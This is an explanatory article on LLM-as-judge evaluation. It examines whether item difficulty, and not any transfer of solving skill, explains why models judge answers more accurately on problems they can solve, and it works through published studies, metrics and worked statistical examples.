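# Item difficulty as a confounder when a model's solving and judging are tested on the same problems

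## Solving a problem, judging an answer, and two ways to compare them

A language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more of it, can solve a mathematics problem or judge someone else's answer to it. Models are now widely used as judges to grade other models on tests, pick the best of several attempts at a problem, and supply the signal from which new models learn. When researchers have one model both solve and judge the same problems, they usually find that it judges more accurately on the problems it can solve.

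When a model's scores for solving problems and for judging answers to them rise and fall together, the obvious explanation is that knowing how to solve a problem helps the model check an answer to it. Another possible explanation is that problems differ in difficulty, and a hard problem can cause a model to get both its own answer and its verdict on someone else's wrong. Difficulty could therefore link the two scores even if the ability to solve contributed nothing to the ability to judge. Telling these explanations apart requires attention to what each score measures and which scores a study compares.

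### One problem, two tasks

Lin, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do Before You Judge*, illustrate judging with a problem about apples. Leo has 20 apples, gives half to his sister, buys a bag of 12 and uses 5 in a pie. How many does he have left? In the solving task, the model is given only this question, and a reply of 17 (20 − 10 + 12 − 5) counts as solved. *Solving accuracy* is how often a model's own answer is correct. Some studies record a single attempt per problem. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, drew 64 attempts from each model on each problem and used the pass rate, which is the share of attempts that were correct. The pass rate distinguishes problems a model always solves from those it solves only occasionally.

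In the judging task, the same model receives the problem again in a separate call, without its earlier work, along with an answer to assess, say 11. The problem and the answer or answers shown with it make up one *item*, and *judging accuracy* is how often the model's verdict is correct. The model can still solve the problem again before giving its verdict, and some judging prompts, such as the one Lin and colleagues print with the apple problem, contain an instruction to do so.

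Judging comes in several forms. The simplest asks for a yes or no on a single answer, and here the judge should reject 11.

In another form of judging, the model sees 17 and 11 side by side and picks the better answer. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *JudgeBench*, built 350 such pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer from the same model. Because judges tend to favour a position, they showed every pair twice with the order swapped and gave no credit to a judge that changed its choice when the order changed. Lin and colleagues avoid pairs because, they argue, choosing between two answers is close to solving a multiple-choice version of the problem, so the score mixes solving with judging.

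In the most demanding form of judging, the judge must find the first wrong step. Suppose whoever wrote 11 also halved the new bag of apples, writing 20 − 10 = 10, then 10 + 6 = 16, then 16 − 5 = 11. The judge should point to the second step. The third step subtracts correctly from a wrong number, which is why only the earliest error counts. *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is the standard test of this kind. It contains 3,400 written solutions in which human experts marked the first error or recorded that there was none.

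*Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?* (Zhang, Fu and Jin, 2026) scores judges strictly. In one case, the problem was to compute tan 315°, and the solution under review reached the correct value, −1, despite swapping the signs of sine and cosine. A judge built on OpenAI's GPT-4 described that mistake but failed the item because it gave the number of the following step. A judge asked only about the final answer would have been right to accept it.

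### Why plain accuracy misleads

A judge can reject correct answers or accept incorrect ones, and its overall accuracy doesn't show which error it makes more often. The *true positive rate* is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and the *true negative rate* is the share of incorrect answers that it rejects. Suppose a lenient judge accepts 90 percent of correct answers and rejects 50 percent of incorrect ones. If 80 of 100 answers are correct, it gets 72 + 10 = 82 verdicts right. If only 20 are correct, it gets 18 + 40 = 58 right. Its accuracy differs only because of the *answer mix*, which is the proportion of correct and incorrect answers it sees.

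The usual remedy is *balanced accuracy*:

balanced accuracy = (true positive rate + true negative rate) / 2

For the lenient judge this is 70 percent under either mix. A judge that accepts everything scores 50 percent, however flattering the mix.

The effect is large in real data. Zhang and colleagues tested a judge built on GPT-5 on 400 solutions to grade-school word problems, 207 of which contained an error. It recognised 97.1 percent of the error-free solutions but located the first error in only 4.8 percent of the flawed ones. Its overall accuracy was 49.3 percent, far from its accuracy on either group. If 90 percent of the solutions had been error-free, the same two rates would have given an overall accuracy of about 88 percent.

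The mix of harmful and harmless responses can also decide which judge looks better. In *Balanced Accuracy*, Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) compare two judges on 1,000 responses, 83 of which broke a rule. Judge A caught 76 percent of the violations and cleared 85 percent of the harmless responses; Judge B caught 57 percent and cleared 92 percent. B has the higher plain accuracy, 90 percent to 85, because most of the responses are harmless, but A has the higher balanced accuracy, 81 percent to 75. They prefer A because the judge will be used to compare how often different models misbehave. On average, the difference a judge reports between two models is the true difference multiplied by (true positive rate + true negative rate − 1), so a true gap of 10 points shrinks to 6.1 points under Judge A and 4.9 under Judge B.

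Pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer avoid this problem because exactly half the answers are always correct. For single answers, balanced accuracy corrects only for the proportions of correct and incorrect answers. Some wrong answers are much easier to spot than others, so a set full of obvious errors will still inflate a judge's score.

Papers in this literature use the name F1 for two different scores. In *ProcessBench*, F1 is the harmonic mean (an average that stays near the smaller number) of accuracy on flawed solutions and accuracy on flawless ones. Lin and colleagues use the version common in machine learning, which combines the share of acceptances that were right with the share of correct answers accepted. This second version does not count correct rejections, so a judge that rarely rejects anything can still score high.

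### Across models and within a model

"Do good solvers make good judges?" can mean two different questions, which studies often conflate. The first is whether models with higher average solving accuracy also have higher average judging accuracy. This tendency is the *across-model correlation*. The second is whether a given model judges more accurately on the problems it solved than on those it did not. The difference between these two judging accuracies is the *within-model association*.

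An invented example with three models and six problems shows how much the two can differ. S means the model solved the problem, J means it correctly judged the answer shown with that problem, and a dash means a failure.

| Model | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | Solved | Judged correctly | Judged correctly, solved problems | Judged correctly, unsolved problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
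| A | S J | S – | – J | – – | – J | – – | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 1 of 2 | 2 of 4 |
| B | S J | S – | S J | – J | – – | – J | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 2 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| C | S J | S J | S J | S J | – J | – J | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Across the three models, the number of problems solved and the number of answers judged correctly are almost perfectly correlated, at 0.98. Within each model, whether it solved a problem is unrelated to whether it judges an answer to that problem correctly. Model A judges correctly half the time both on problems it solved and on problems it didn't, B two thirds of the time on both, and C every time. Someone could therefore find the best judge of the three by picking the best solver, but A's solving record wouldn't help them tell which of its verdicts to trust.

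Pooling all 18 entries makes matters worse. The verdicts are then right in 7 of the 9 solved cases and 6 of the 9 unsolved ones, a gap of 11 percentage points that none of the three models has on its own. The gap appears because C, the best judge, contributes more of the solved cases, while A contributes more of the unsolved ones.

The reverse pattern is just as easy to construct. Suppose Model D solves four of six problems and judges three of those four correctly, but neither of the other two. Model E solves two of the six and judges both correctly, along with two of the other four. Each model judges more accurately on the problems it solves, but D solves more problems than E and judges fewer correctly, three compared with four.

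Psychologists know this trap well, because they often measure differences between people and then draw conclusions about what happens within one person. *Trade-Off vs. Common Factor* gives the example of typing. Good typists are fast and accurate, so faster typists tend to make fewer errors, but any one typist makes more errors on days when they type faster. Kievit, Frankenhuis and colleagues (2013) collect many such cases in *Simpson's paradox in psychological science* and argue that researchers overlook them more often than they report them.

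A similar example comes from work on judges, with prompts as the groups instead of models. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, examined a judge that scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Its scores correlated with the reference scores at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among replies to the same prompt. Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, which don't help in choosing among replies to the same prompt.

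Lin and colleagues compared solving and judging both across and within the same eleven models. They found a clear link across models but mostly weak links within them. Zhang and colleagues, who use the phrase "within-model association", found large links within models.

Even a large within-model association between solving and judging leaves many exceptions. In the tangent case, the GPT-4 judge had solved the problem itself but misjudged the answer. On another item, it failed to calculate how long someone spends on meditation and yoga in four weeks, but then correctly approved a written solution that gave 34 hours.

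### Confounders

A *confounder* is a third factor that affects both measured quantities and so links them even if neither affects the other. Churilov, Hayward and colleagues (2025) give the example of cigarette lighters in *Conducting descriptive epidemiology and causal inference studies using observational data*. Carrying a lighter doesn't cause strokes, but it may go with a higher risk of stroke because smokers carry lighters and smoking causes strokes.

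They also separate two questions that are easy to confuse in the lighter case. The first is whether people who carry lighters have more strokes, and the answer can be yes. The second is whether carrying a lighter raises a person's risk, which depends on what would happen if that person's habits were different. The same distinction applies to models. We can find out whether a model judges better on the kind of problems it solves by counting. Whether it would judge answers to a particular problem better if it became able to solve that problem is a question about *causal transfer*, and counting solved and unsolved problems can't answer it while difficulty can affect both scores.

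Comparisons across models have a different possible confounder, which is general ability. A larger or better-trained model may do better at almost everything, including solving and judging. Lin and colleagues raise this possibility about their own across-model trend.

### What depends on the answer

People most want judges for problems that models fail to solve. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, collected 70 research-level mathematics problems from university faculty, and the models they tried, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, left 38 unsolved. Models can produce plausible attempts at such problems faster than experts can check them. A judge that is reliable only on problems it could have solved would do little to reduce that checking. Human graders can have similar trouble. The annotators for *ProcessBench* had doctoral-level training in mathematics and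 only had to find errors, but they grew hesitant when they were unsure how to solve a problem, and the organisers ended up supplying reference solutions.

The within-model association between solving and judging is useful for deciding how far to trust a judge, whatever its cause. If a model's verdicts are right 60 percent of the time on problems it fails, users can plan for that accuracy on such problems. The cause matters when someone wants to improve the judge. Training the model to solve more problems will improve its verdicts if solving ability causally transfers to judging, but it will improve only the model's answers if difficulty accounts for the whole association.

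These findings also help in choosing a judge. Lin and colleagues observe that developers often pick one by its solving scores or leaderboard rank, and warn that the top solver may not judge reliably. Choosing a judge means comparing models, so a correlation across models between solving and judging is enough, provided it holds for the problems being judged. Zhou and colleagues found that the form of this correlation changes with difficulty.

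A high solving score is also weak evidence of how well a model judges in absolute terms. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in correct proofs from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad and had 20 models grade the results out of seven points. Models now solve competition problems of this kind very well, but none of the 20 matched the human grades as closely as two human graders matched each other.

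## What same-problem studies report

Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4 and GPT-5 the same 800 mathematics problems twice, once to solve and once to judge. They used all 400 *ProcessBench* items from GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and a random 400 of its 1,000 items from MATH, a collection of competition problems. They instructed each model to act as an expert mathematics tutor.

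An attempt counted as correct if its final answer was, and a verdict counted as correct only if it gave the number of the first wrong step, or −1 for a solution with no errors. Zheng and colleagues had generated the solutions with twelve open-source models from the Qwen and Llama families, so neither of the two models tested was judging its own work. Each model did both tasks three times.

### The gap between solved and unsolved problems

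Zhang and colleagues then sorted each model's verdicts by whether the model had solved the problem.

| Model | Problems | Verdicts right, solved problems | Verdicts right, unsolved problems | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | GSM8K | 48.6% (553 of 1,139) | 6.6% (4 of 61) | 42.0 (35.1 to 48.9) |
| GPT-5 | GSM8K | 50.2% (587 of 1,169) | 16.1% (5 of 31) | 34.1 (20.8 to 47.4) |
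| GPT-4 | MATH | 61.5% (220 of 358) | 23.0% (194 of 842) | 38.4 (32.6 to 44.2) |
| GPT-5 | MATH | 70.5% (258 of 366) | 24.6% (205 of 834) | 45.9 (40.4 to 51.4) |

The percentages and intervals are as published. The counts are derived from them, given 400 problems and three runs per row. In every row, chance alone would produce a gap this large less than one time in a thousand, according to both a chi-square test and Fisher's exact test.

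These within-model associations are large. The model solved and judged each problem in separate calls, so a lucky attempt couldn't have improved the paired verdict. The association must come from something that differs between problems, whether that is the model's understanding of each problem or the problem's difficulty.

In the table, both models judged solved MATH problems more accurately than solved GSM8K problems, although MATH is much harder. Neither explanation fully accounts for this. A difference in the proportion of flawed solutions between the two groups may partly explain it, since both models judged flawless solutions far more accurately than flawed ones.

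Zhang and colleagues describe the link in causal terms in some places and warn against doing so in others. They write in their abstract that problem-solving expertise "supports stronger assessment performance", and later call the transfer from solving to judging "real but incomplete". In their limitations, they caution against reading the association as "a purely causal transfer effect", because "shared item difficulty may influence both outcomes". This caution is too weak, because "purely" suggests that at least part of the gap is causal. The design can't separate a causal effect from the effect of difficulty, so the causal part could be zero.

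GPT-5 also beat GPT-4 at both solving and judging, which they take as consistent with their hypothesis. But with only two models, the same one would lead on both tasks half the time even if the tasks were unrelated. On MATH, GPT-5's lead in solving was only 0.7 points.

In four examples, GPT-4 succeeded at either solving or judging but failed at the other. It solved the tangent problem and a problem about how many good days were left in a month, but misjudged a solution to each. The good-days solution went wrong at step 2, where it miscounted the days remaining, but GPT-4 objected to a different counting mistake at step 5. GPT-4 failed to solve the meditation problem and a problem that gives a + b = 7 and a³ + b³ = 42 and asks for 1/a + 1/b, but correctly judged a solution to each. For the algebra problem, it approved a solution that correctly reached 21/43.

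In both cases where GPT-4 judged correctly without having solved the problem, the solution it approved had no errors. A judge that approved everything would also have been right in both cases, so they are weak evidence that GPT-4 can check reasoning it can't produce.

### Three runs of one problem

The chi-square test compares the counts in each row with those we would expect if solving and judging were unrelated. GPT-5's verdicts on MATH were right 463 times out of 1,200, or 38.6 percent. At that rate, about 141 of its 366 verdicts on solved problems would have been right, but 258 were.

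For this row, Zhang and colleagues report a chi-square value of 224.33. The counts in the table reproduce that value exactly with the usual continuity correction, a small adjustment for whole counts. They also reproduce the other three values, 39.38, 12.71 and 162.32. The tests therefore treated each row as 1,200 independent trials, although it contained only 400 problems.

If a model fails a problem on the first of three runs and is almost certain to fail it again, the second and third failures add little information. The test still gives them the same weight as failures on different problems, so the published intervals are too narrow.

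How much too narrow depends on how closely the runs agree. If ρ is the correlation between runs of the same item, the intervals should be wider by a factor of roughly

√(1 + 2ρ)

The intervals need no change if the runs are unrelated (ρ = 0), but they should be √3, or about 1.73, times as wide if the runs always agree (ρ = 1). Zhang and colleagues don't report how often the runs agreed.

In the worst case, GPT-5's interval on MATH widens from 40–51 points to about 36–55, which is far from zero. Both GPT-4 results also remain clearly different from zero. GPT-5's result on GSM8K is much less certain because it rests on 31 failed attempts, possibly from as few as 11 problems, and only five of the paired verdicts were right. Its interval would run from about 11 to 57 points, and the formula for it is unreliable with so few cases. Averaging the three runs for each problem before testing would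 have avoided treating them as independent.

Wider intervals would correct only the estimate of how large a gap chance could produce. If difficulty lowers both solving and judging scores, it will produce a gap just as reliably in a sample of 10,000 problems.

### GPT-5's low score on MATH

Zhang and colleagues report that GPT-5 solved only 30.5 percent of the MATH problems. This is surprisingly low, since GPT-5 scored 99.4 percent at its high reasoning setting on Artificial Analysis' *MATH-500 Benchmark*, which uses 500 problems from the same collection. Its score of 97.4 percent on GSM8K in the 2026 study is much closer to what one would expect.

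The two tests didn't use exactly the same MATH problems, and Zhang and colleagues don't report which reasoning setting they used. Still, a difference of almost 70 points needs an explanation, and they don't give one. They also don't say where they got the correct answers or how they compared the model's answers with them. The sample *ProcessBench* item that Zheng and colleagues print includes the problem, the written solution and the position of its first error, but no correct answer for scoring a new attempt.

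This doesn't establish that the scoring was faulty, but a scoring error would affect the main result because the solving score determines which problems count as unsolved. GPT-5's MATH row counts 834 of 1,200 attempts as unsolved. If the model's true failure rate was closer to 1 percent, only about a dozen attempts really failed, and the 45.9-point gap mostly compares solved problems with other solved problems. Until someone explains the score, the MATH results deserve less weight than their narrow intervals suggest.

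The judging scores are also lower than earlier results would suggest. GPT-4 and GPT-5 located the first error in at most 10 percent of flawed solutions, while Zheng and colleagues measured 70.0 percent on GSM8K and 54.4 percent on MATH for GPT-4o, which is older than GPT-5.

One possible reason is that *ProcessBench* numbers steps from zero, so a judge that counts from one will give the wrong number even when it finds the right step. GPT-4's verdict on the tangent problem is consistent with this, since it described the right mistake but gave a number one too high. Its verdict on the good-days problem isn't, because it picked out a different mistake. Zheng and colleagues avoided the ambiguity by including each step's number in the prompt. Zhang and colleagues don't publish their judging prompt, so we can't tell from these two cases how often this happened.

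### Four models on JudgeBench

Tan and colleagues compared solving and judging across four models to test whether checking an answer is easier than producing one. The models date from 2024, so their scores are outdated, but the comparison shows how easily readers can mistake an across-model result for a within-model one.

To build their 350 pairs, Tan and colleagues had GPT-4o answer each question several times and kept only the questions it got right sometimes but not always. They designed the test this way because they assumed that a model that can't answer a question consistently will also struggle to tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The final set had 154 questions on general knowledge, 98 on reasoning, 56 on mathematics and 42 on programming.

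| Model | Solved | Judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% |

Across these four models, the two scores correlate at 0.99. Tan and colleagues conclude that a judge's ability to verify a pair is "highly correlated with its ability to solve the problem itself".

The figures are averages over all 350 problems, though that sounds like a claim about individual problems. GPT-4o solved 191 problems and judged 198 pairs correctly. It could have judged correctly on all 191 problems it solved, or on as few as 39 of them. If solving and judging were unrelated, the overlap would be about 108. All three cases produce the same row in the table, so the table can only show how solving and judging are related across models.

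Solving and judging scores are also less closely related within individual subjects. In programming, all four models solved more problems than they judged correctly. Claude, for example, solved 88.1 percent and judged 64.3 percent correctly. In mathematics, all four did better at judging, with Gemini solving 37.5 percent and judging 64.3 percent correctly. GPT-4o was the best of the four at judging mathematics but third at solving it.

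The judging prompt may have strengthened the overall correlation because it told the model to write its own answer to the problem before comparing the two it was given. GPT-4o's accuracy was 56.6 percent with this prompt and 50.9 percent with a shorter one that asked only for a choice.

Judging accuracy also varied with which model had written the answers. Tan and colleagues built a second set of 270 pairs from answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, again keeping only questions that the model answered inconsistently. Claude's judging accuracy fell from 64.3 percent on the original set, which GPT-4o had written, to 44.8 percent on this one, while GPT-4o's fell only from 56.6 to 53.9 percent. On each set, the model that hadn't written the answers judged them more accurately. Because the questions changed along with the answers, the comparison can't separate their effects.

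### Judges that compare their own answers

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) made a larger comparison across models, testing 11 judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families on competition mathematics, multiple-choice factual questions and short programming tasks. Each judge compared its own answer with an answer from each of seven other models, without being told which model had written which. The researchers showed every pair in both orders and calculated judging accuracy only from pairs in which exactly one answer was correct.

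Across 11 models, solving and judging accuracy correlated at 0.795 in mathematics, 0.708 on factual questions and 0.899 in programming. These figures are rough because the sample is small. The 95 percent confidence interval around 0.708 runs from about 0.19 to 0.92, and even that is calculated as if models from the same family were independent.

Chen and colleagues conclude that models that solve problems accurately are also better at recognising correct solutions from others. Their design doesn't test that directly, because the judge always chose between its own answer and another model's, and the other model's was the right choice only when the judge had failed to solve the problem.

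If two models judged pairs of answers by always choosing their own, without examining either one, their judging scores would exactly match their solving scores. A stronger solver with the correct answer in 80 of 100 pairs would score 80 percent as a judge, and a weaker solver with the correct answer in 30 would score 30 percent.

Some of the real judges came close to this. When Qwen2.5-72B got a mathematics problem wrong and the other model got it right, Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86 percent of the time, so it judged at most 14 percent of those pairs correctly. Because such pairs were rare, 96.6 percent of its choices in favour of its own answer were still right.

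In mathematics and on factual questions, the better solvers were more likely to choose their own answer when it was wrong. Their overall judging accuracy was still higher because they had fewer wrong answers. Solving and judging accuracy can therefore have a strong positive correlation across models even when better solvers judge less accurately on the problems they fail.

These scores came from judges that gave a verdict without reasoning first. The judges were less likely to choose their own wrong answers when they reasoned step by step, and models trained to reason at length made this mistake least often.

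Chen and colleagues recommend checking how well a model solves problems in a subject before using it as a judge there, which requires only an across-model correlation. They also suggest directing human reviewers to problems that the judge is likely to get wrong itself, which requires a within-model association. Their data offer some support for the second suggestion when a judge assesses its own answers, but much less evidence about a judge that compares answers from two other models, which is the more common use.

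A judge may pick its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, rather than because it favours itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) raises this objection to the study by Chen and colleagues and proposes comparing such choices with the judge's choices when neither answer is its own. Across 16 models and nine datasets, this comparison substantially reduced the apparent self-preference. Some of that preference may therefore be poor judgement on problems the model can't solve, but the comparison doesn't show whether the model judges poorly because it can't solve them or because they are hard.

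## Why a link appears even when solving does not help judging

To get from the gaps of 34 to 46 points that Zhang and colleagues found to the conclusion that solving helps judging, an argument needs two premises:

- A model judges answers more accurately on the problems it solved than on the ones it failed.
- Nothing else that affects judging differs between those two groups of problems.

The gap is well supported, apart from the doubts about how the MATH attempts were scored. The assumption that nothing else differs is false, because a model is more likely to fail a hard problem than an easy one. Sorting problems by whether the model solved them therefore also roughly sorts them by difficulty.

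Comparing two models on the same questions gives an idea of how strong this sorting is. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), whether one model answers a multiple-choice question correctly correlates at 0.40 to 0.52 with whether another does. If two models have the same overall accuracy, a correlation of 0.46 means that each is 46 points more accurate on the questions the other got right than on those it got wrong. That is as large as the biggest gap between solved and unsolved problems that Zhang and colleagues report. It arises because many of the same questions are hard for both models, not because one model's correct answers helped the other.

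Hard problems are also harder to judge. Zhou and colleagues found that judges wrongly reject more of the correct answers to them.

### What causal transfer means

Causal transfer means that making a model better at solving a problem also makes it better at judging a solution to that same problem. Suppose a model solves the tangent problem in 3 attempts out of 10 and, in 5 attempts out of 10, correctly judges the written solution that swaps the signs of sine and cosine. Someone then improves the model so that it solves the problem 9 times out of 10, without changing the problem, the solution or the judging prompt. There is causal transfer if the model now judges the solution correctly more than 5 times out of 10 because it has become better at solving the problem.

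*On the definition of a confounder* (VanderWeele and Shpitser, 2013) gives a general form for claims about cause and effect. Y₁ is the outcome a case would have if the supposed cause were present, and Y₀ is the outcome it would have if the cause were absent, regardless of whether it is actually present. The average causal effect is the average of Y₁ minus the average of Y₀ over the same cases. Here the cases are items, the supposed cause is the model's ability to solve the problem, and the outcome is whether its verdict is correct.

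For any one model and problem, a researcher can see how well the model judges when it can solve the problem or when it can't, but not both. Comparing solved with unsolved problems uses different problems to estimate the missing outcome. This works only if the model would have judged both groups of problems equally well, on average, had it been equally able to solve them.

If solving helps judging, the cause must be the ability to solve the problem, because the judge never sees the recorded attempt. Editing the record to turn a wrong answer into a right one would not change any verdict.

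In a causal graph, an arrow runs from each cause to whatever it affects. Here, arrows run from the problem's difficulty to both the model's ability to solve it and the verdict, and from ability to the recorded attempt. The dispute is over whether to add an arrow from ability to the verdict.

Even without the disputed arrow, ability and the verdict are still connected through difficulty. Statisticians call this a *backdoor path*, a path between a supposed cause and an outcome that starts with an arrow pointing into the cause. Comparing problems of equal difficulty would block this particular path.

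VanderWeele and Shpitser warn against adjusting for everything associated with both the cause and the outcome, because some adjustments create bias. They define a confounder as a variable that belongs to some smallest set sufficient to remove the confounding, and they consider only variables that the supposed cause doesn't affect. Item difficulty can meet this definition, but the answer a judge works out while judging can't, because the ability to solve the problem affects whether that answer is right. Comparing only verdicts in which the judge's own answer was right would remove part of the effect under study.

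### Three readings of "solving helps judging"

People who say that solving helps judging may have different mechanisms in mind, and not all of them involve causal transfer.

The judge may work out its own answer and compare it with the one given. Such a judge rejects 11 in the apple problem because it got 17. If judges work this way, skill does transfer from solving to judging, because a model that learns to solve the problem will have the right answer to compare with.

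Zhou and colleagues found signs of this in the reasoning that judges write before giving a verdict. They sampled 5,000 correct answers at each difficulty level and used GPT-4.1-mini to look for mistakes in GPT-4o's reasoning about them. When GPT-4o rejected a correct answer to a hard problem, its reasoning contained a mistake 39.1 percent of the time. They conclude that faulty reasoning causes many of the wrongful rejections.

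That figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A judge that rejects a correct answer, for whatever reason, will often write something false to justify the rejection. Zhou and colleagues also counted mistakes only in wrongful rejections, so the figure can't be compared with the rate among correct verdicts.

Their stronger evidence is that judges had a balanced accuracy below 50 percent, worse than guessing, on hard reasoning problems, some with only three options. This can happen when a judge compares each answer with its own wrong answer. If a judge always picks a wrong option on a three-option question, it rejects every correct answer because none matches its own. It rejects an incorrect answer only when the two wrong choices differ, which happens half the time if both are random. Its true positive rate is 0 and its true negative rate is 50 percent, so its balanced accuracy is 25 percent.

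With ten options, two random wrong choices differ eight times in nine, and the same judge would reach 44 percent. This fits the finding that scores fell below chance on the reasoning problems but not on ten-option knowledge questions. If difficulty only made verdicts more random, scores would fall towards 50 percent but not below it. The result favours the comparison mechanism but does not prove it, because a tempting wrong option could also mislead a judge that never worked out an answer.

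Alternatively, both tasks may draw on the same knowledge. Knowing that sine is negative and cosine positive in the fourth quadrant helps a model compute tan 315° and spot the swapped signs in someone else's solution. Whether judging improves then depends on how the model became able to solve the problem. Teaching it the rule about signs should improve both tasks. If it only memorised that the answer is −1, it would solve the problem every time but be no better at finding the faulty step, especially as the faulty solution also ends in −1.

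A model can also have the relevant knowledge and not use it when judging. *The Validation Gap* (Bertolazzi, Mondorf and colleagues, 2025) tested four small models on word problems that required adding two single-digit numbers. All four computed the sums correctly every time. The models then judged solutions that made the same mistake twice, such as stating that 5 + 8 = 16 and concluding that Jane has 16 apples. Each flawed solution was paired with a correct one, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B classified both correctly in only 12 percent of pairs.

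Bertolazzi and colleagues traced the failure to parts of the model's lower and middle layers that check whether the number in the sum matches the number in the conclusion. The correct sum is fully available only in higher layers. When they added the model's internal state at layer 22 to layer 1, its accuracy on the repeated mistakes rose by about 81 points. Before that change, perfect solving ability contributed almost nothing to these verdicts. The result may not carry over to larger models, or to judges that write out their working and can refer back to the sum.

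The remaining possibility is that general ability improves both solving and judging. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single statistical factor accounts for 75 percent of the variance in the scores of 156 models on 10 benchmarks. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar figure of almost 70 percent, although two further factors were larger than chance would produce. Models that do well on one benchmark therefore tend to do well on others, and they may also judge well.

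General ability may explain why models that solve more problems also judge better. It can't by itself explain why one model judges more accurately on the problems it solves than on those it fails, because its general ability is the same on every problem. A correlation due to general ability also doesn't mean that solving helps judging. Better training might raise both of a model's scores, but if general ability were the only link, enabling the model to solve one more problem wouldn't improve its verdict on that problem.

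### Where the gap comes from

When solving and judging take place in separate calls, we can work out exactly what produces the gap. Let p be the probability that the model solves a given item on a fresh attempt, and q the probability that it correctly judges the answer shown. Both can vary from item to item.

Once we know p and q for an item, the result of the solving call doesn't help us predict the result of the judging call, so the probability that both succeed is p × q.

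*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) applies the same reasoning to two models that answer the same questions. It splits each score into the model's expected score on that question and a random remainder. The two models' remainders are unrelated, so any covariance between their scores comes from the expected scores. The same is true when one model does two tasks in separate calls.

This kind of independence is hard to get with people. Wang (2025) points out in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that humans can't completely forget their previous thoughts, but a language model can attempt a question afresh as often as a researcher likes.

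Write p̄ and q̄ for the averages of p and q over all items. The model solves a share p̄ of the problems, and it both solves and judges correctly on a share equal to the average of pq. This gives

judging accuracy on solved problems = (average of pq) / p̄

judging accuracy on unsolved problems = (q̄ − average of pq) / (1 − p̄)

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

gap = (average of pq − p̄q̄) / (p̄(1 − p̄)) = Cov(p, q) / (p̄(1 − p̄))

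The *covariance*, Cov(p, q), is positive when the items the model is more likely to solve are also the ones it is more likely to judge correctly. If p or q were the same for every item, the gap would be zero. The gap comes entirely from differences between items, and the formula is the same whatever causes them.

The size of the gap also depends on the denominator. GPT-5 solved 30.5 percent of attempts on MATH, where its gap of 45.9 points implies a covariance of about 0.097. On GSM8K it solved 97.4 percent, and its gap of 34.1 points implies a covariance of about 0.009. When a model solves nearly everything, a few unusual items, such as badly worded problems that it can neither solve nor judge, can produce a large gap. This is a reason not to compare gap sizes across datasets with very different solving rates.

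We can also divide the covariance by grouping items according to their shared difficulty:

Cov(p, q) = covariance between the group averages of p and q + average covariance within groups

The part between groups reflects shared difficulty. It is positive if the model is worse at both solving hard problems and judging answers to them. The part within groups comes from problems that are easier or harder for this model than their shared difficulty predicts. This part includes the effect of model-specific knowledge. For instance, a model that has seen many modular arithmetic problems may be better at solving them and judging answers to them than it is with other problems of the same shared difficulty.

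Neither part directly measures causal transfer. If a judge compares answers with its own, difficulty lowers its judging accuracy partly by making its own answers wrong, so the between-group part includes some real transfer. The within-group part can include effects other than transfer, such as wording that confuses this particular model in both tasks. The within-group part can also be small simply because the model finds the same problems hard as other models do.

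### A 25-point gap without transfer

Suppose a test contains 100 easy problems and 100 hard ones. The model has a 90 percent chance of solving each easy problem and a 90 percent chance of judging the answer correctly. For each hard problem, these chances are 30 percent and 50 percent. Suppose also that raising the model's chance of solving a problem would not make its verdicts more accurate.

| Problems | Verdicts right, solved problems | Verdicts right, unsolved problems | Gap |
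|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 81 of 90 (90%) | 9 of 10 (90%) | 0 |
| Hard | 15 of 30 (50%) | 35 of 70 (50%) | 0 |
| All | 96 of 120 (80%) | 44 of 80 (55%) | 25 points |

Whether the model solved a problem makes no difference to the verdict among easy problems alone or among hard problems alone. The gap appears only when we combine the two sets, because easy problems make up 75 percent of the solved group but only 12.5 percent of the unsolved group. This resembles Simpson's paradox, which psychologists debated decades ago when they gave people two memory tests on the same words.

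The formula gives the same result. The average of pq is (0.81 + 0.15) / 2 = 0.48, and p̄q̄ is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, so the covariance is 0.06. Dividing by 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 gives 0.25.

Suppose a developer reads the 25 points as the benefit of solving a problem, and trains the model until it solves 90 percent of the hard problems too, up from 30 percent. If that reading were right, judging accuracy on hard problems would rise by 0.6 × 25 = 15 points, from 50 to 65 percent. In this example it stays at 50 percent. The 25-point gap disappears even though the model's verdicts haven't changed, because the model is now equally likely to solve every problem.

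### Why a wider range of difficulty gives a bigger gap

The size of the gap depends on which problems the researchers put in the test. In the next table, the averages stay at 60 percent for solving and 70 percent for judging, and an item with a solving probability 3 points higher still has a judging probability 2 points higher. Only the distance between the easy and hard halves changes.

| Solving probability, easy and hard | Judging probability, easy and hard | Gap |
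|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 77% and 63% | 2.8 points |
| 80% and 40% | 83% and 57% | 11.1 points |
| 90% and 30% | 90% and 50% | 25.0 points |
| 100% and 20% | 97% and 43% | 44.4 points |

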